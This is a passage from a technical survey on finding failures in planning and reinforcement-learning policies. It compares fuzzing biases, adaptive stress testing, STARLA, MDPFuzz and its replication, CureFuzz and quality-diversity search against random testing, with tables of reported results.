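| Graph network, Delivery | 18.2% | 17.5% | 21.6% | 17.3% | 23.3% |
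| Graph network, Reward | 39.6% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 45.8% | 41.5% |
| Graph network, Gripper | 24.1% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 21.1% | 24.4% |
| Graph network, Visitall | 41.3% | 59.4% | 51.9% | 51.1% | 58.6% |

At least one of the new biases outperformed both older methods in eight of the twelve ASNets domains and four of the six graph network domains. Most of the improvement over uniform walks came from running the policy at all, and the choice of bias usually added only a few points. The detour bias did at least as well as policy cost in every ASNets domain, but with graph networks it did 4.3 points worse in Gripper and 7.5 points worse in Visitall.

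An earlier experiment supports the view that the policy's own behaviour is what matters. In 2023, Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, in *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions*, tried a bias that used only the estimated distance to the goal and never ran the policy. In Satellite its hit rate was 61.9%, below the 75.0% for uniform walks and far below the 92.3% for policy cost. (Their "loopiness" bias is essentially what the 2024 paper calls the detour bias, so the names are not comparable between the two papers.)

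Uniform walks did best in Floortile and MatchingBlocksworld, two domains with dead ends. This is probably because the fuzzer always moves to a state from which the policy fails. If that state is an undetected dead end, every later state is a dead end too. The results with exact distances fit this explanation, since the exact surface bias can recognize every dead end. On the smaller set of states for which Eisenhut and colleagues could calculate it, its hit rate was 31.4% in Floortile, compared with 3.9% for the estimated version. In MatchingBlocksworld it was 66.4%, compared with 13.5%.

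Exact distances made less difference in most other domains, with exceptions such as Scanalyzer, where they raised the detour bias's hit rate from 62.8% to 89.3%. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that new biases will help much, since even these theoretically ideal ones were generally not much better.

Schuler and colleagues tested the same ASNets as the 2022 study but found almost no benefit from policy cost in Blocksworld (19.4%, against 19.7% for uniform walks), where the earlier study had found a very large one. The fuzzers differed in several ways, but the oracle may explain much of the gap. In 2022, every failure in Blocksworld counted as a bug because every state there is solvable. The later oracle had to find a better plan to confirm a bug. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023), that oracle confirmed 34.7% of the Blocksworld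 states as bugs, while at least one of the oracles compared confirmed 69.2%. A fuzzing bias can therefore lead to more bugs without changing the measured hit rate.

The hit rates also don't reflect differences in speed, because both studies compared equal numbers of states from each fuzzer. In VisitAll, Schuler and colleagues' uniform fuzzer generated an average of 96 states within the hour, and the policy-cost fuzzer generated 29. If their hit rates of 84.0% and 90.4% held for the whole pools, the pools would contain about 80 and 26 bugs, respectively. Confirming a bug also takes time, so weighting makes most sense when the oracle is the slow part of the process.

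### Choosing a walk length, a time budget and a bias

A maximum walk length of 5 is a reasonable starting point. Steinmetz and colleagues chose it because it worked well across their benchmarks, and the later studies of biases kept it. Longer walks get further from the initial state, but with weighting, every extra step requires more policy runs, and the walk still yields only one endpoint. If the tester needs states from late in a long run, adding a few widely spaced states from that run to the initial pool probably takes less computation than using longer walks. Wide spacing helps because neighbouring states on the same run tend to reveal the same error.

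The time budget depends mainly on how fast the policy is. With the 2024 limits and a policy that takes 0.2 seconds per decision, each step of a walk takes up to 40 seconds and an average walk up to two minutes, so an hour may yield only about 30 states. If the policy took a millisecond per decision, the same walk would take less than a second. A tester can time a few hundred decisions beforehand to see whether a weighted pool of useful size is realistic.

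A uniform pool is a sensible first choice of bias because it takes little compute and gives a baseline. Kang and colleagues make a similar case for random testing in simulators, where it outperformed several more elaborate methods. The detour bias is a good next choice for ASNets, and for graph networks policy cost is worth trying too. If many failures turn out to be unavoidable, better dead-end detection is likely to help more than another bias. *Bug Hive* (2024), a public software package, includes a testing engine and connects it to both kinds of policy.

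Comparing two policies requires running both on the same test states. A biased pool depends on the policy that guided it, so *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) uses uniform walks when comparing successive versions of ASNets during training.

Neither kind of pool is a representative sample of the states a policy will meet in use, because random steps include actions the policy would never choose, and weighting deliberately favors states likely to give the policy trouble. None of the goal-reaching bugs in these experiments lies on the policy's run from the initial state, since that run reached the goal and the policy therefore reaches it from every state along the way. The bugs matter if the system may start somewhere else, or if a person or an unexpected event may move it off the policy's usual path. How likely that is depends on where the policy will be used,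 which the fuzzer does not take into account.

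## Searching for failing runs in stochastic environments

In classical planning, a start state is a complete test. When outcomes are random, the tester also has to record what the environment did. A test is then a start state plus either the sequence of outcomes or the random seed behind them. (A seed is a number that initializes a program's random number generator, so the same seed gives the same outcomes.)

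A single passing run is weak evidence that a policy is safe in a stochastic environment. In the earlier example, a truck that brakes at once from (6, 3) drives off the end in 3.7% of runs if each braking attempt fails with probability 0.1. A tester would need 80 runs from that state for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the probability of failure were one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs. Testers therefore search for failures instead of repeating runs until one fails.

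### Start states, outcomes and observations

A tester can change where the run starts, what happens during it, or what the policy observes. A failure from a new start state shows that the policy is weak in some part of the state space. A failure under outcomes the tester chose, such as a gust of wind or a faulty brake, shows that the model allows a bad run, though perhaps a very improbable one. If the tester changes only the observations, a failure shows that the policy is sensitive to sensor errors or tampering, though it might have done well had it observed the true state.

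*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that lets testers set the start state, alter the environment partway through a run or distort an observation. Most reinforcement-learning simulators have a "reset" function, which starts a run, and a "step" function, which carries out an action. The tool wraps both so that the tester's own code can run before and after each of them. In a demonstration on a car that must rock its way out of a valley, Gross and colleagues used the gradients of the network controlling the car to find small distortions that would change the car's action. Most of the vulnerable states were near the start of the run or where the car was building up momentum.

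### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treated the search for outcomes as a reinforcement-learning problem of its own. A second learner takes the role of the environment. At each step it observes the simulator's state sₜ and chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as the strength of the wind or the movement of another vehicle. The policy under test responds as usual. The learner's task is to find the most likely run that ends in failure:

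maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁), where sₙ is a failure state.

The reward has three cases:

- If the run ends in failure, the learner receives a constant R_E, which is usually 0.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d measures how far the run was from failing.
- At every other step, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so among failing runs the most probable one has the highest total. The table shows this for the truck that brakes at every step from (6, 3).

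| Braking attempts | Result | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, works, works | Stops with three cells left | 0.729 | −0.32 |
| Fails, works, works, works | Stops with no cells left | 0.0729 | −2.62 |
| Fails, works, fails | Ends one cell past the end | 0.009 | −4.71 |
| Fails, fails, works | Ends two cells past the end | 0.009 | −4.71 |
| Fails, fails, fails | Ends three cells past the end | 0.001 | −6.91 |

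If d is the number of cells left, the first run scores −0.32 − 3 = −3.32 and the second scores −2.62. Both score higher than every failing run, so the learner would do best by letting the truck stop. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large gap between R_E and −d. Multiplying d by a large number would not be enough here, because d is 0 in the second run. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses the penalty −α − β × distance, with both constants very large. The α term makes any failure score higher than any safe run, and the β term gives higher scores to safe runs that came closer to failure.

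Likelihood matters because a search that ignores it can nearly always find some failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the policy's lane too late for any policy to avoid a crash. A search that returned only such cases would be of little use.

However, a likely failure is not necessarily a bug, and none of the failures in the table is one. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing runs, not the probability of the most likely one. Here the failure rate is 3.7%, while the two most likely failing runs have a probability of 0.9% each. Estimating the failure rate from a biased search requires reweighting the search results.

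The standard reward also does not depend on how severe a failure is, so a scrape counts as much as a head-on collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to account for severity as well as likelihood.

In many simulators, the tester can't read the state or set disturbances directly. For these, Lee and colleagues had the learner choose a random seed at each step. Their algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. It follows branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, then adds a new seed and finishes the run with random ones. It uses the run's score to update the estimates along that branch. At the end, it returns the best seed sequence found, which the tester can replay.

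They applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and searched for near mid-air collisions in encounters of two or three aircraft. They also used a differential version, which runs two simulators in parallel and looks for failures of the new system that the older one, TCAS, would have avoided. This helps find regressions, but it has the same weakness as a seed-bug, because the better system can still do worse under one particular set of outcomes.

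Falsification is a closely related method. The tester writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the truck always stays on the line". A robustness measure gives each run a number that is positive if the run meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if it violates it. For the truck, this could be the smallest number of free cells ahead at any point. An optimizer searches for the run with the lowest robustness. In the table, this is the run with three failed attempts, which finishes three cells past the end of the line but is only a ninth as likely as the failures that adaptive stress testing favors. Falsification therefore suits a tester who has precise requirements but no trustworthy probabilities. Like the other searches here, it cannot prove that no failure exists. In FOND planning, which also has no probabilities, a fuzzer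 can look ahead through the possible outcomes instead.

### Testing around a reference run

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, first looked for a successful run without using the policy at all, and then tested the policy at the dangerous points along it. The method works as follows:

1. Starting from the initial state, try actions in a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another. Repeat each action several times to see its different outcomes.
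2. Back up whenever the search enters an unsafe state, and stop when it reaches the goal. The successful path is the reference run.
3. Mark the boundary states, which are states on the reference run where the search tried another branch and had to back out.
4. Replay the reference run's actions up to a boundary state and hand control to the policy.
5. Let the policy act for a fixed number of steps, and count the test as failed if it enters an unsafe state. Repeat the test and record the share of failures.

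The number of repetitions in step 1 is log(1 − c) / log(1 − p), where p is the smallest outcome probability and c is the desired confidence. With p = 0.1 and c = 90%, this gives 22. The 90% applies to one outcome of one action, so if a search depends on seeing ten such outcomes in different places, the chance of seeing them all is about 35%.

Tappler and colleagues also varied where the policy takes over. In one set of tests, it takes over a few steps before or after each boundary state. Another set goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With four actions and k = 2, this gives 4² = 16 tests per boundary state.

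The tested agents had learned to play Super Mario Bros. with different sets of moves. Each test ran ten times and gave the agent 40 steps. After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with the most moves failed about 38% of the basic boundary tests. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. Tests near boundary states also revealed failures that tests at those states had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a cluster.

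The reference run shows that the goal was reachable from each boundary state, so these failures are more informative than crashes from arbitrary positions. However, the percentages apply only to the chosen states. Ten repetitions are also few, since a policy that fails 5% of the time from a given state has a 60% chance of passing all ten. The main experiments compared agents with each other and did not include random testing, so they do not show how many of the failures a simpler method would have found.

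In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) also objected that a single reference run may not pass through all the dangerous situations, and that trying every action repeatedly takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

### Evolving failing runs with STARLA

STARLA, a method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, starts from runs of the policy and recombines them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates in a population. STARLA doesn't execute most of the candidates, which saves time if the simulator is slow.

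1. Run the policy from random start states to create the first population.
2. Group states for which the network gives similar values to every action. In the Cart-Pole task, where a cart balances a pole, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups.
3. Train a fault predictor on these runs and a sample from the policy's training. The predictor is a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and it estimates the probability of failure from which groups of states a run visits.
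4. Score each run by its total reward, its predicted probability of failure and how decisively the policy chose its actions. Low reward, a high predicted probability and indecision all count in a run's favour.
5. Create new candidates. Crossover cuts two runs at states from the same group and swaps their endings, without executing the result. Mutation slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole, and executes the policy from there.
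6. Keep the best runs on each score and repeat for up to ten generations, storing every run that passes the threshold on at least one score.
7. Execute the stored candidates and keep those that really fail.

On held-out runs, the predictor had a precision and recall of 97% in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. It was less reliable on the runs that the search put together. In Cart-Pole, STARLA executed an average of 5,441 runs, including 5,313 that it expected to fail, and found 2,367 failures. More than half of the runs it expected to fail did not produce a valid failure.

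STARLA still beat random testing with the same number of executed runs. The table gives averages, which for STARLA are over 20 repetitions. The rows that include the first population also count its 1,500 runs towards the budget.

| Task and budget | Runs executed | Failures, STARLA | Failures, random testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, first population free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
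| Cart-Pole, first population included | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| Mountain Car, first population free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| Mountain Car, first population included | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

The lower figure for each task is the fairer one unless the tester already has suitable runs. The policies were also easy to make fail. Random testing made the Cart-Pole policy fail in about a third of runs, because the standard reward did little to discourage leaving the track, which Zolfagharian and colleagues had chosen as the failure. They expected far fewer failures in real systems, and the results do not show how well the predictor would learn from only a few failures.

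### Random testing is a strong competitor

Comparing methods over equal numbers of runs favours a method that spends a long time choosing each run. STARLA took an average of 65 minutes in Mountain Car. Random testing completed about 870 runs of a similar task per minute on the server that Kang and colleagues used for their July 2026 benchmark. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would complete about 5,700 runs in 65 minutes and, at the failure rate in the table, find about 750 failures, compared with STARLA's 466. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledged that random testing might do better when simulation is fast.

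Kang and colleagues compared random testing, the fuzzers MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, and three other methods. QDFuzz searches for failures with different behaviour, G-Model generates unusual tests with a diffusion model, and SeqDivFuzz ends a run early if it resembles previous ones. They ran each method for 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. They chose policies that rarely failed under random testing, with failure rates of 1.1% in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and 7.2% in the driving simulator CARLA.

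| Method | Crashes, MountainCar | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Standard deviation of CARLA crashes | Types of crash, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 4.5% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 55.1% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 68.2% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 9.4% | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 41.6% | 7.4 |
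| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 66.9% | 8.4 |

Random testing came second in the two simpler tasks, largely because of its speed. In BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests caused a crash, compared with 1.8% of random tests, but random testing ran more than three times as many tests. In CARLA, the simulator takes up most of the time, so choosing tests carefully slows a method down only slightly. Every method ran only about 1,900 to 2,400 tests there.

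Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes more important as tasks get harder. The CARLA results fit this conclusion but are noisy. QDFuzz averaged 38 more crashes than random testing, which is less than the standard error of QDFuzz's average, about 59. MDPFuzz's lead of 134 is more convincing because it is nearly twice its standard error of 72.

Kang and colleagues found that searches are often evaluated without a comparison to random testing. Such evaluations cannot show whether a search justifies the computation it uses. A comparison should give random testing the same start states, hardware and time as the search, repeat both several times and report the spread of results. If simulation takes most of the time, the comparison should also use equal numbers of executed runs.

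### Many copies of one failure

A search that has found one failure tends to continue near it, looking for more. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if the initial seed input or the run differed at all, so thousands of "unique" crashes may have the same cause. They therefore also grouped the runs by similarity, and the last column of the table shows the result. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two types, while random testing found about half as many crashes but six types.

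Different tests can expose the same failure. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's failing tests fell into eight groups by start configuration but only two by behaviour. The number of groups depends on the clustering method, so a tester should also watch a few runs from each group. Kang and colleagues found that the robot fell forwards in one group and backwards in another.

This problem usually shows up as a rising number of failures while the number of groups stays the same. The tester can then restart the search elsewhere or switch methods. The initial seeds that led to crashes barely overlapped between Kang and colleagues' methods, which supports using more than one method. Gross and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the initial force on a lunar lander. Evolutionary search and fuzzing found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially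 unsafe when pushed down and to the right.

Simple rules can help describe each group, and they can be more useful to an engineer than hundreds of separate runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate STARLA's failing runs from ordinary ones. One resulting rule for Cart-Pole describes a situation where the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the policy has to push the cart off the track to keep the pole up.

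### Unrealistic tests

STARLA's mutations directly change the cart's position and speed or the pole's angle, so they may create states that no ordinary run could reach. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues kept the initial speed fixed to avoid invalid tests. A test may be invalid if it has values outside the range seen in ordinary runs, if objects overlap, or if every available policy fails on it.

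Where possible, the tester should reach the test state by applying actions from a normal start, as Tappler and colleagues did. Changes to observations should stay within the sensors' measured error. Kang and colleagues also ran a second, independently trained policy and counted a crash only if that policy completed the task. This removes impossible tests but also discards real bugs that the two policies share.

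Adaptive stress testing can also be unrealistic because it relies on the disturbance model to determine which events are likely. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. Suppose the truck's brakes get wet, so that after one failed attempt the next fails with probability 0.5. Two failures at the start of the run would then have a probability of 5%, instead of 1% under independence. The tester should compare the model with data from real use, and repeat the search with different assumptions to see whether the same failures still rank as the most likely.

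### Failures that vanish on replay

A failure is much less useful to a developer who cannot reproduce it. Replaying a run from the same start state with the same seeds shows whether it is reproducible, while running the policy from that state with new seeds shows how often it fails there. In an exact replay, the truck's brakes will fail, work and fail again, and it will go off the end every time, but only 3.7% of runs with new seeds will fail.

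If an exact replay of a run gives a different result, the test setup is probably at fault. Lee and colleagues' method requires all randomness in the simulator to come from the generator that the tester seeds. A component breaks this requirement if it has its own generator or depends on the timing of parallel processes. The tester can find the problem by replaying the run several times and looking for the first step at which the states differ.

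The failures STARLA finds need particular care because crossover joins pieces of different runs. When the policy departs from the planned run during execution, STARLA gives the policy the recorded state as input instead of the real one, and the run continues if the policy then chooses the planned action. A failure confirmed this way may therefore depend on a false observation.

Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the two states were usually similar, with a cosine distance below 0.25 in 94% of cases in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. However, cosine distance ignores magnitude. If one cart's position, velocity, pole angle and angular velocity are all twice another's, the distance between the two states is zero. A stricter test would run the policy from the same start state without replacing any observations, and separately report the failures that occur only with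 replacements.

A replay file should contain the start state, the seeds, the actions, any altered observations and the versions of the policy and simulator. It should also store the random outcomes if the simulator can reproduce them directly. After a repair, the policy may take a different path and use the random numbers in a different order, so the old seed may no longer make the brakes fail at the same moment. The repaired policy could then pass only because it never faced the original problem.

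## Measuring what the tests have covered

Software testers often measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have executed. A line that no test has run may contain an error, so testers can target those lines next. This measure is almost useless for a neural policy. A small network calculates the scores of its actions as W₂ · max(0, W₁s + b₁) + b₂, where s is the state and the trained numbers W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ contain everything the policy has learned. The same few lines of code run for every state, so a single decision gives 100% line coverage.

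Line coverage still makes sense for the code around the network, such as the check for applicable actions or the rule against revisiting states during a run. A tree ensemble also has branches that depend on the state, but tests can reach every leaf of every tree and still miss most of the combinations of leaves that determine a decision.

### Substitutes for line coverage

Researchers have instead measured the states in the tests, the runs that follow from them, or the activity inside the network.

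| Measure | What it records | What full coverage would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fact combinations | Which pairs (or larger sets) of variable values have occurred together in a test state | Every possible pair has occurred, but larger combinations may be missing |
| State grid | Which cells of a grid over the state variables contain a test | Every cell has at least one test, but other states in the cell may behave differently |
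| Density | How common a run's states are in a statistical model of earlier runs | Nothing, because the scale has no upper end |
| Predicted novelty | How badly a network trained on earlier runs predicts a target for the new states | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Neuron activation | Which neurons have exceeded a threshold in at least one test | Every neuron has been active once, in some state |
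| Behaviour | Which cells of a grid over descriptions of the run, such as landing speed, contain a test | Every behaviour the grid distinguishes has occurred, though some may be impossible |

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several variants of the grid. One measures whether tests reach the edges of the state ranges seen in training. Another measures the share of all possible state-action pairs that the tests cover. A deterministic policy picks only one action per state, so with four actions, its own runs can cover at most 25% of the pairs.

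Measuring coverage by neuron activation requires access to the network's internals and treats each input separately. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) argued in *MDPFuzz* that this does not suit runs, which can be any length and whose states depend on each other. A single odd decision is also often harmless. When they forced a driving policy to steer hard left or right in one frame out of 100, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. With half the frames altered, only 11.5% did.

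The network's activations in crashing runs did differ from those in normal ones. A detector trained on this difference scored between 0.78 and 0.97 for the five policies tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activations may therefore be more useful for raising an alarm during a run than for deciding when to stop testing.

### The novelty filter on three states

The random-walk fuzzer of Steinmetz and colleagues has an optional novelty filter. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true together in that state but in no state in the pool. The filter accepts a state if its novelty is at most a threshold D.

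Suppose a delivery robot's battery is full or low, the floor is dry or wet, and the load is light or heavy. The pool contains one state: full, dry, light. The fuzzer then generates three more, in this order:

| New state | What the pool lacks | Novelty | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, wet, heavy | A wet floor | 1 | Accept | Accept |
| Low, dry, heavy | A low battery | 1 | Accept | Accept |
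| Low, wet, light | A low battery on a wet floor | 2 | Reject | Accept |

With D = 2, the four states in the pool now contain all 12 possible pairs of facts. A problem with thirty true-or-false variables has more than a billion states but at most 1,740 pairs to cover. It has up to 32,480 sets of three facts, so the filter takes more computation as D rises. Steinmetz and colleagues used D = 2 because D = 1 rejected too many states and larger values took too long.

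In the 2022 experiments, the filter hardly changed how often the fuzzer found bugs in most domains, but the bugs were more varied. The table gives results for goal-reaching bugs without and with the filter. A bug region is a group of bug states connected by actions.

| Domain | Pool states that were bugs | Bugs with a unique pair of facts | Bug regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64.3% → 64.4% | 64.2% → 70.9% | 4.4 → 7.6 |
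| Satellite | 88.7% → 85.7% | 65.9% → 72.9% | 4.4 → 5.2 |
| Scanalyzer | 29.0% → 28.5% | 64.9% → 73.0% | 3.3 → 5.8 |
| Storage | 51.3% → 44.5% | 38.8% → 58.3% | 1.1 → 7.1 |
| Transport | 56.2% → 50.9% | 37.0% → 58.4% | 1.1 → 5.7 |
| VisitAll | 87.1% → 86.9% | 71.2% → 81.9% | 6.3 → 9.5 |

The filter selects states for new pairs, so the rise in unique pairs is expected. The number of regions is better evidence because the filter does not depend on how states connect. In Storage and Transport, the unfiltered fuzzer found about one region per problem, so most of its bugs were neighbours. The filter did not help in MatchingBlocksworld, where the share of bugs fell from 4.8% to 1.1% and the number of regions from 0.7 to 0.5.

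### How MDPFuzz scores a run

MDPFuzz needs no list of facts, so it also works in simulators with continuous states. It searches for start states from which the policy crashes:

1. Sample random start states to create a pool.
2. For each one, run the policy from that state and from a slightly altered copy. Divide the difference in total reward by the size of the change to get the state's sensitivity.
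3. Pick a start state from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity.
4. Mutate it by making small random changes, for example to the positions of other cars, and check that the result is valid.
5. Run the policy and save the start state if the run ends in a crash.
6. Otherwise, add the mutated state to the pool if its run earned less reward than the original's or was unfamiliar. Return to step 3.

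Lower reward is a rough sign that the policy is closer to crashing. To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz uses Gaussian mixture models, which approximate a distribution by adding up several bell curves. One model estimates p(s), the density of single states in earlier runs. The other estimates p(s, s′), the density of pairs of consecutive states. The density of a whole run is

p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

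Each bracket estimates how common the next state is after the current one. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so its start state goes into the pool. MDPFuzz then updates both models with the run. This raises the run's density to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as new. Checking a run this way takes about 0.25 seconds, however many runs came before, whereas comparing a run with 3,000 stored ones took 157 seconds.

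The product is very sensitive to the length of the run because slight differences at each step compound. A run of 100 states has 99 brackets. If each is 0.9, their product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 12,500. (A density can be greater than 1, unlike a probability.)

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on five policies, three times each, for 12 hours per run. Two policies drove cars in CARLA. The others controlled aircraft in ACAS Xu (a collision-avoidance system), three agents in Coop Navi that must reach landmarks without colliding, and the BipedalWalker robot. MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes per policy, and it found fewer for all five when run without the familiarity score. In ACAS Xu, the version without the score found almost nothing new after four hours, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the next eight. Pang and colleagues took these results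 as strong evidence that the score helps, but they did not compare either version with random testing.

### What the replication found

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* found serious errors in the original code. In Coop Navi, the program stored references to start states instead of copies. These states changed as each run progressed, so the pool filled with the final states of runs. The code also included an unguided version for only one task, and that version was slower than necessary because it calculated densities it didn't use.

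With the errors fixed, the unguided version found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four use cases, all except CARLA. Much of the gain came from speed. In those three, the unguided version needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in twelve.

Mazouni, Spieker and their co-authors then rewrote both versions from scratch, added three use cases and included random testing as a baseline. Each method ran 5,000 tests, so a faster method could not find more failures by running more tests. They repeated each experiment five times, or three times in CARLA.

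| Use case | Unguided version compared with MDPFuzz | Both compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 175% more failures | More failures |
| CARLA | 33% more failures | More failures |
| BipedalWalker, Cart Pole, Coop Navi, Taxi | No significant difference | More failures |
| Lunar Lander | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The familiarity score therefore did not help even when computing it took no time away from testing. In practice, it also more than doubled the total running time in every use case except CARLA, where the simulator is slow. Most densities were close to either zero or infinity, so changing the threshold made little difference. None of 20 combinations of the other two parameters made the score worthwhile.

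The rest of MDPFuzz, which mutates start states and keeps those with lower reward, was enough to beat random testing in six of the seven use cases. In Lunar Lander, where only the initial force on the spacecraft varied, neither fuzzer beat random testing. In four million evenly spaced tests, the policy failed about 0.5% of the time, so 5,000 random tests would find only about 25 failures. Because the failures were clustered, searching by small mutations should have helped, and the replication does not explain why it did not.

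### Curiosity in CureFuzz

CureFuzz, the method in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaces the mixture models with two small neural networks of the same design. The target network T has fixed random weights. The predictor P is trained to reproduce T's output on every state the tests visit. The novelty of a state is the prediction error, ||T(s) − P(s)||², and the novelty of a run is the average over its states. The error is small for states similar to those P has often been trained on and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes the same technique, called random network distillation, as a way to make learning agents explore video games.

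CureFuzz favours start states whose runs are highly novel, earn low reward or end in a state that changes a lot after a small mutation. The table gives the average number of crashes per 12-hour campaign. For the three full methods, this average is taken over five campaigns.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
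| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz also found more distinct crashes than MDPFuzz, but the size of the gap depended on how fine a grid was used to count them. For the first CARLA policy, with five bins per variable, CureFuzz found 10.0 types of crash and MDPFuzz found 9.0. With 100 bins, the counts were 89.4 and 29.8. In BipedalWalker, every crash counted as distinct.

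State coverage has the same problem. In that CARLA task, CureFuzz covered 8.0% of the cells with five bins, 3.4% with ten and 0.01% with 100. A start state in Coop Navi consists of 12 numbers, so a grid with 100 bins per number has 100¹², or 10²⁴, cells. MDPFuzz covered 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of them, or about 500,000 cells. Pang and colleagues' campaigns of the same length ran about 531,000 tests there, so nearly every test probably fell in its own cell. If so, coverage measured little more than the number of tests.

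### Searching for different behaviour

Quality-diversity search defines variety by what the policy does during the run. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested two such methods. (Their "faults" are failures in the terms used here.) The first, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Choose two numbers that describe a run. For Lunar Lander, they are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground.
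2. Divide their ranges into a grid, here 50 by 50, and fill some cells with random tests.
3. Pick a test from the grid, mutate its start state and run the policy.
4. Place the new test in the cell that matches its run. If the cell already has a test, keep the one with the lower reward.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and at the end extract the failing tests from the grid.

The second method, Novelty Search, ignores reward and favours tests whose behaviour is far from that of their nearest neighbours. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing, with 5,000 tests and ten repetitions. The largest gains reported are for the two quality-diversity methods on Lunar Lander.

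| Use case | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | About equal |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites also filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did. Its gain in the number of failures was slightly larger, so it found more kinds of failure mainly because it found more failures. In the other two use cases, neither method found significantly more kinds of failure than random testing did.

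The variety of failures also depends on the description chosen. In Lunar Lander, the searches found failures with many different landing positions, but the final states were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. An engineer might reasonably count these as one failure. In BipedalWalker, the description also affected the number of failures found. Novelty Search found 90% more than random testing with one description and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites varied less and always found at least 11.5% more than random testing.

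*Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, extends the method to random outcomes and uses those outcomes to define a general description that needs no knowledge of the task. It also makes a more modest claim, that the search improves diversity "without significantly reducing fault discovery". At the ICTSS conference in 2025, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues presented a similar grid for spreading a reusable test suite over the state space.

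### Whether the newer methods escape the criticism

The complaint about speed does not apply to CureFuzz, whose calculations take about 0.01 seconds per test or less, compared with nearly a second for MDPFuzz in the slower tasks. The other objections are harder to dismiss, because CureFuzz's evaluation did not include random testing and used the original MDPFuzz code as a baseline. soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ* also builds on that code. It is unclear how many of the code's errors carried over, but outperforming the original MDPFuzz is weak evidence that CureFuzz is effective.

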